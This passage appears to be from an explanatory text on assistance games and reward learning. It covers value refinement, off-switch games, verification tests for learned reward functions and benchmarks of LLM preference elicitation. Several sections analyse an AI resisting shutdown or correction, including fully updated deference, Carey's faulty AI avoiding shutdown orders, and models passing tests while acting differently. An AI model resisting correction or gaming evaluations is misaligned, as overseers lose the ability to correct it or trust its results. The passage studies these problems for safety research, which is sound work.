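| Use the values the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on those values, and it would still push Derek into poetry |
| Use her values at the time, but forbid any effect on how they develop | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| Consider only the next reward | The AI is less capable, and clickbait still pays because its harm comes later |
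| Use one set of values that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may turn her into a person who rejects it |
| Act only if every reward function she could come to have rates the result at least as highly as inaction | With Bob, only inaction qualifies |

The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues proposed, allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. It could permit a tutor to teach someone mathematics if she would approve before, during and after. The rule requires a list of the versions of her that might come to exist and a definition of inaction, and both are hard to specify for an assistant that she talks to every day. The examples with Bob and Derek are deliberately simple, and they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would.

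### When changing a valuation helps

A ban on all influence would also stop an assistant from helping someone work out what she wants. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) calls this kind of reflection *value refinement*, in which a person divides an option into more specific versions and evaluates each.

Suppose the principal values soup at 5 without having thought about which soup. She expects that, on reflection, she would value one of tomato and chicken at 7 and the other at 3, but she does not yet know which. If she just orders soup, she is equally likely to get either, for an average of 5. If she thinks first, she can order the one worth 7. In general,

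E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂] = U₀

where u₁ and u₂ are the values she will give the two versions, q is the probability that the vague option would turn out to be the first version, and U₀ is her present valuation of that option. The gain comes from choosing the better version instead of accepting a mixture.

The theorem assumes that the principal thinks the versions may differ in value and can choose between them. Reflection must use no resources, or at least fewer than the expected gain justifies. Her present valuation must also equal the average of the valuations she expects to have after reflection, which London and Mohseni call the *refinement reflection principle*. Like unriggability, this means that the inquiry cannot push her valuation in a predictable direction. If she knows that her assistant's questions tend to talk her into sandwiches, she should expect her valuation of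 sandwiches to rise, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also covers only reflection that makes her existing commitments more precise, which excludes conversions like Bob's.

Refinement can sometimes avoid a trade-off. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and more compassionate than anything she had considered, so she does not need to decide how much each value matters.

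It can also help people who disagree. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. Each thinks any gain for one is a loss for the other, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If each cares about nothing else, dividing the fruit by parts gives both everything they want, rather than the half they would each get from an even split. The gain from dividing by parts is largest when their priorities are opposite and disappears when their priorities are identical.

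London and Mohseni prove a general version for Nash bargaining, a standard model in which the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Their proof assumes that neither party loses when more agreements become possible. This does not always hold in Nash bargaining, so the result is most secure in cases like the orange, where the two parties' priorities mirror each other.

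They also prove a theorem about two-player games in which one player's gain initially equals the other's loss. If one player refines an action, the total reward in the best equilibrium rises above zero on average. Both players must share the same beliefs about the refinement and expect it to leave their payoffs unchanged on average. The proof also assumes that the changes in their payoffs are not negatively correlated. Chess and poker do not qualify, because their rules guarantee that one side's gain is the other's loss. The theorem does not show that the players will reach the best equilibrium.

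### Whether a confident assistant can still be corrected

Leading questions can make an assistant confident too early, and its confidence affects whether it lets the principal overrule it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes the basic model of this problem, the off-switch game, in which an assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the principal decide.

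Suppose the assistant could throw away a pile of papers, and it puts the probability that they are rubbish at 60%. Throwing them away is worth 10 to the principal if they are rubbish and −10 if they are not. Acting immediately has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a reward of 0. If the principal always decides correctly, proposing the action has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the assistant should defer to her.

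The advantage of deferring shrinks as the assistant learns more. When it is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is better only while the assistant is less than 90% sure. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that a robot never disables its off-switch if the human is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

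Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers this a basic flaw in relying on uncertainty, and calls it the problem of *fully updated deference*. An assistant that wants information from the principal does better to resist being switched off, learn everything useful from her, and then act without her. It may resist from the start, because it can foresee that it will eventually stop learning. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the original off-switch paper had already noted that an assistant with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

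If the assistant eventually learns the right reward function, resisting correction may serve the principal well. But it may settle on a wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that considers only one kind of goal, filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it asks, and once it learns that the answer is red, it has no further reason to listen to people.

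The post includes replies from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 assistance-game paper. He objected that the AI in this example could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would keep learning and act cautiously. Russell also argued that small errors need not be disastrous. If an AI's reward function differed from the true one by 0.1% and people still received 99.9% of the possible reward, they would probably be far better off than through their own efforts. On the concern that an AI might resist in order to keep learning, he replied that an AI unsure whether people would accept its continued observation should ask permission for that too.

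Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule people can currently write would end up far from human values once it had used all the evidence worth collecting. An AI with a perfect rule would need no correction, but if the programmers had made a mistake in the rule, the AI would not let them fix it. The disagreement is about whether the assistant could become confident in a model that the principal can no longer correct.

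Russell's answer depends on the quality of the prior and the model of human behaviour, and even small errors in that model can sometimes badly distort the inferred reward. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant in a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game will respond properly to shutdown requests if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the assistant knows everything the human observes and that the human never asks it to shut down when continuing would be better.

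*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples of what a programming error can do. In one, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one system out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the AI calculates 2 or 54 and always takes the risk. The AI is uncertain about θ but never questions the formula, which contains the error. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. No other case earns more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human recommends.

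Letting her order a shutdown before the loss occurs makes no difference if the AI treats the order only as evidence about θ, because the AI expects to gain by continuing under either value. If the designers program the AI to obey every shutdown order, she can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one, which raises the average reward to 0.9.

However, a faulty AI may be able to avoid the situation in which the shutdown order works. Carey considered giving it a large reward for shutting down, but then even a correctly programmed AI shuts itself down and does nothing useful. Another method compensates the AI for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down, so it has no reason to resist. In the simplest version, this works if avoiding the order leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit. Carey concluded that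 designers need a shutdown mechanism that requires as little of the system as possible to be correct, for example only one small module that they have verified.

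## Testing whether the right reward function was recovered

An assistant that has learned the wrong reward function can still earn high reward in training, be confident in its belief and satisfy its partner. These signs are easy to check, but designers can't rely on them to tell whether the assistant needs correcting.

An assistant can earn high reward without having recovered the principal's reward function. Suppose the principal always wanted coffee during training, and coffee was always cheaper than tea. An assistant that buys the cheaper drink earns full reward until tea becomes cheaper. A shared reward can also be high because the principal did most of the task.

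The assistant's confidence shows only that the evidence favours one of the reward functions it has considered, and the true one may not be among them.

A partner's satisfaction depends partly on things other than whether the agent recovered the right reward function. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants rated four language models on how well the conversation matched their preferences, how engaging it was, and how likely the model was to know their preferences. The first two ratings were the most strongly correlated, so a high rating for matching preferences may partly reflect an enjoyable conversation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) compared simulated users' ratings with a rubric that was the same for everyone. One user's ratings fell below the rubric score for 11.0% of replies and another's for 21.5%. This difference partly reflects the users' temperaments.

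The table lists the tests roughly from weakest to strongest. The later ones rely less on assumptions about the assistant, but a trial provides only evidence from a sample, whereas an alignment test can provide a proof.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of a familiar kind | The assistant can predict the principal's answers | Situations unlike those in the questions |
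| Alignment test | The assistant's best plan is also best for her, if it acts on its answers | Choices that the tested environment does not offer |
| Distance between reward functions | The two functions are similar overall | Whether the remaining difference matters |
| Regret in new environments | She loses little reward there | Environments that nobody tried |
| Trials with unfamiliar people | The assistant can help someone whose habits it has not learned | Rare kinds of people and situations |

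### A short test with a guarantee

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) designed a "driver's test" for robots in *Value Alignment Verification*. They call a robot ε-aligned if, from any starting state, its policy comes within ε of the highest reward possible under the principal's reward function. The robot does not need her exact reward function, as long as it behaves well by her standards.

The exact version, with ε = 0, assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features and that the robot acts optimally for its own weights. A designer who knows the principal's weights can build the test as follows:

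1. Find the best actions in every state under her weights.
2. For each best action a and worse action b, calculate the difference in the discounted feature totals that follow, Δ = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b).
3. Require the robot's weights w′ to satisfy w′ · Δ > 0 for every such difference.
4. Remove any requirement that follows from the others.

Any robot that meets the remaining requirements is exactly aligned in that environment. The inequality must be strict, because a robot that values everything at zero would satisfy w′ · Δ ≥ 0 and could do anything.

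Suppose a bag of coffee is worth 2 to the principal and a box of tea is worth 1, so her weights are (2, 1). The test uses two pairs of shopping baskets. In the first pair, the basket she prefers has one more bag of coffee and one fewer box of tea than the alternative, a difference of (1, −1). In the second pair, the basket she prefers has one fewer bag of coffee and three more boxes of tea, a difference of (−1, 3). The table multiplies each difference by three sets of weights.

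| Weights | (1, −1) | (−1, 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: (2, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | −2 + 3 = 1 | – |
| Assistant: (3, 2) | 3 − 2 = 1 | −3 + 6 = 3 | Passes |
| Assistant: (1, 2) | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 6 = 5 | Fails |

An assistant passes if its weight for tea is more than a third of its weight for coffee but less than its full weight for coffee. The principal's ratio of tea weight to coffee weight is 1/2, and the passing assistant's is 2/3.

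The principal and the assistant can still disagree about exchange rates inside the range. Suppose a shop offers five boxes of tea for three bags of coffee. The principal would refuse, because the trade is worth −6 + 5 = −1 to her. The assistant would accept, because it values the trade at −9 + 10 = 1. If no shop makes such an offer, the difference does no harm. Otherwise, the designer should add the comparison (3, −5) to the test, because the assistant with weights (3, 2) would fail it. Adding (2, −1) would not help, because every assistant that passes the original test would also pass that comparison.

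The number of queries depends on what the tester can learn about the assistant. Here k is the number of features, and d is the largest number of states that can follow a single action.

| What the tester can ask for | Queries for an exact test |
|---|---|
| The assistant's weights | 1 |
| Its reward for chosen states | At most k |
| Its estimates of the long-term value of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) |
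| Its preferences between trajectories | A number that grows logarithmically with the required precision, if the trajectories are random |
| Its actions only | No finite number is enough |

Watching an assistant's actions is not enough because it may behave differently next time. If it makes a serious mistake in a given state 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks there. Brown and colleagues therefore tried several ways of choosing which states to check. In simulated grids, the most accurate of these chose informative sequences of states and was almost always right. Tests that used weights or preferences made no errors.

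In one of these grids, a robot had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Two comparisons were enough to test any robot that met the assumptions. One checked whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to walking further, and the other checked whether it preferred walking on land to entering the water.

Most people cannot write down the weights of their own reward function, so Brown and colleagues built approximate tests for a driving simulation from answers to comparisons. With simulated people, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one needed only six of the original 100 comparisons. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. The designer should build such a test from answers the assistant has not seen, since an assistant trained on the same comparisons could pass just by fitting them.

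Checking a reward function takes fewer questions than discovering one. In the earlier lottery example, five questions narrowed the value of a sandwich to an interval of width 1/32. A tester who already believes the value is 0.7 can check it to within 0.01 with two questions. The assistant should choose the sandwich over a lottery with a 69% chance of soup, and the lottery when the chance is 71%.

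Brown and colleagues proved a similar result for whole reward functions. If a tester can design any environment and see the robot's complete policy there, two environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and the same true reward function. The proof uses the fact that a robot is ε-aligned everywhere if its reward for each state is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the true one. At γ = 0.9, errors of up to 0.05 per state can therefore reduce the principal's return by at most 1.

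All these guarantees hold only if the assistant acts on the reward function its answers imply. A language model might answer every comparison correctly and still act differently when it does the shopping.

### Distances between reward functions

When a designer knows both reward functions, as in a simulation, a distance can summarise how much they differ. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because equivalent reward functions can contain different numbers, as do those with and without the bonus for the first slice of bread.

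The best-known distance, EPIC, comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts each function to a standard form without potential shaping, and then calculates

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two converted functions. Correlation is unaffected by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, so EPIC also ignores differences in units. The distance is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exact opposites.

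In the shopping example, no choice affects later ones, so there is no shaping to remove. If the amounts of coffee and tea vary independently and by the same amount, the assistant with weights (3, 2) is at a distance of 0.06 from the principal and the one with weights (1, 2) is at 0.32. The smaller distance identifies the better assistant, but it doesn't show that this assistant would misjudge the offer of five teas for three coffees.

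Two reward functions can also be a small EPIC distance apart and still lead to opposite actions. Suppose the principal values espresso at 101, filter coffee at −99 and no coffee at 0. The earlier coffee machine gives each drink half the time, so pressing the button is worth 1 on average and she should press it. An assistant that values the drinks at 99 and −101, with no coffee still at 0, gets an average of −1 and never presses it. The two sets of values are almost perfectly correlated, and if the three outcomes count equally, their EPIC distance is about 0.006.

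A distance between reward functions is *sound* if a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound. STARC distances avoid the problem by using the transition function. In this example, they compare the averages, 1 and −1, which are opposites. The result then applies only to this machine, because both would press the button on a new machine that always makes espresso.

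Calculating EPIC exactly requires the reward for every possible transition, so *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes exact calculation as feasible only in small environments. Reward distances are also hard to use with real people, because nobody can write down a person's full reward function.

### New environments and unfamiliar partners

Regret directly measures how much reward the principal loses when the assistant's reward function differs from hers. The designer puts the assistant in a situation that was absent from training, lets it act, and scores the result by the principal's reward function. The assistant with weights (3, 2) has no regret on either pair of baskets in the test, but a regret of 1 when the shop offers the five-for-three trade. New environments are most useful when reward functions that fit the existing evidence lead to different actions.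 In an environment where every option is good, even a poor estimate will produce little regret.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare the overall results of hypothetical policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant. Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked which of two patients should come first. Participants answered about 40 questions each. The researchers chose questions that did not depend on which policies are possible today, so that the resulting weights can also score new policies if the supply of donors or the patient population changes.

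Scored with these weights, the current US policy achieved 66% of the best result possible in hindsight, and an optimised policy achieved 95%. This shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the weights are right, because the same weights produced the scores. Predicting participants' answers is a better test of the weights. Language models that also had people's written explanations predicted those answers no more accurately than the weights did.

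Testing an assistant in a new environment with the same partner will not show whether it depends on that partner's habits. For example, some of the jointly trained pairs described earlier always set off in the same direction, which a new partner would not know to do. Changing the task and the partner separately helps to show which change causes a failure.

| | Familiar task | New task |
|---|---|---|
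| Familiar partner | The assistant should succeed | Failure suggests that it learned the wrong reward function |
| New partner | Failure suggests a private convention or a wrong model of how people act | Failure could have either cause |

The new partner should at first have the same goal as the old one. Otherwise, the assistant may fail only because it has not yet learned the new goal. The designer should also measure what each partner achieves alone, because a capable person can make a useless assistant look successful. Real people also adapt to an assistant's faults in ways that simulated partners may not.

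### Language models and hidden preferences

In several evaluations from 2025 and 2026, a language model has to discover a simulated user's hidden preference by asking questions. Comparing the model's score with its score when it is told the preference shows whether it failed to ask or couldn't do the task.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask about preferences that will matter only in later tasks. In one example, a user dislikes crowded or loud events but never mentions it. If the agent doesn't ask, it later accepts an invitation to such an event while the user is offline. The benchmark has 20 simulated users with 284 such preferences in total.

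Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, handled 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks correctly without special instructions. When told the relevant preference, they handled 82.5% to 96.7% correctly. The researchers chose tasks that an agent would probably get wrong without knowing the preference, so the low scores are partly by design. Instructing the models to ask questions helped little, and the best score was 32.1%. When told to ask one question per session, seven of the eight did, but only 6% to 10% of their questions concerned a hidden preference.

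Some preferences cannot be found by asking alone. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant had at least one question they could answer only after getting examples or an explanation. In a shopping simulation based on this idea, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the user's preferences. When it had to learn them in up to five turns of conversation, users ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested volunteered explanations of technical features, so they never uncovered preferences that depended on such explanations.

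A model can produce a good final result without finding the user's preferences. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on travel planning with users who only hinted at what they wanted. For example, a user who wanted direct flights might mention a packed schedule. The table compares models within each study.

| Study and model | Preferences uncovered | Final result |
|---|---|---|
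| Qian and colleagues: GPT-4o | 15% | Score of 0.71 out of 1 |
| Qian and colleagues: Claude 4 Sonnet | 42% | Score of 0.61 out of 1 |
| Saracay and colleagues, clothing: GPT-5.2 | 46% | Right item 56% of the time |
| Saracay and colleagues, clothing: GPT-4.1-mini | 54% | Right item 42% of the time |

The travel scores come from a version in which models could recommend several options and only the best one counted. When GPT-4o could recommend only one option of each kind, such as one flight and one hotel, its score fell to 0.33.

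Asking can also make the result worse. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested 21 models on ten kinds of task, where simulated users had preferences about how the model should explain its answer. They scored the benefit of asking as

100 × (asked − generic) / (told − generic)

where each term is how well the answer matched the user's preferences: after asking, with no information about the user, or with the preferences supplied. A score of 100 means that asking worked as well as being told, and a negative score means that a generic answer would have been better. The score was negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task. Models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, although they could ask five. Their answers also became less accurate, falling from 65.2% correct for generic answers to 61.8% when told the preferences and 60.1% after asking.

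Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) found similarly mixed results in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, where models had to work out a user's unstated goals from a plan. None of the models asked questions unless instructed to. When the models asked questions, Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct answers on block-stacking problems rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen3.5-27B's share on planetary-rover problems fell from 52% to 37%. Averaged over all domains, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the user did not have rose from 11% to 36%. The simulated user sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes gave false information, so the results reflect the quality of the simulated user's answers as well as the models' questions.

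A partial score can be high even when the whole answer is usually wrong. On satellite problems, Qwen identified 74% of the goals without asking questions, but its whole answer was correct only 12% of the time. The 74% included goals that the researchers had given it.

Even when a model discovers a preference, it may not use it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) separates four errors: never discovering a preference, neglecting or contradicting it later in the conversation, leaving it out of the final answer, and applying it only partly. The most common errors among the four small models tested were neglecting or contradicting a known preference and applying it only partly, and asking more questions would not fix either.

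### A checklist for diagnosing failures

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Its answers are right, but new cases go wrong | Several reward functions fit the answers, a word means something different to the principal, or a feature is missing | Test cases where the remaining reward functions disagree, and ask her what is wrong with the result |
| It succeeds with only one partner | It relies on a private convention or a wrong model of how people act | Keep the goal the same and change the partner |
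| It becomes more confident without new evidence | It counts the same observation twice, or treats a missing correction as approval when nobody was watching | Trace each rise in confidence to a separate observation |
| It is confident, but she keeps correcting it | The true reward function is not among those it considers | Add new features or hypotheses and repeat the inference |
| It scores well but discovers few preferences | It guessed, had several attempts, or left most of the work to her | Allow one attempt, and compare the result with what she achieves alone |
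| It discovers a preference but does not act on it | It forgot the preference or cannot apply it | State the preference just before the task and see whether the error disappears |
| Asking makes the result worse | It misread the answers or inferred goals she does not have | Compare the result with a generic answer and with one based on her stated preferences |
| It passes the test but acts differently at work | It learned the test questions, or its answers do not guide its actions | Use new questions and check its actions in the same situations |
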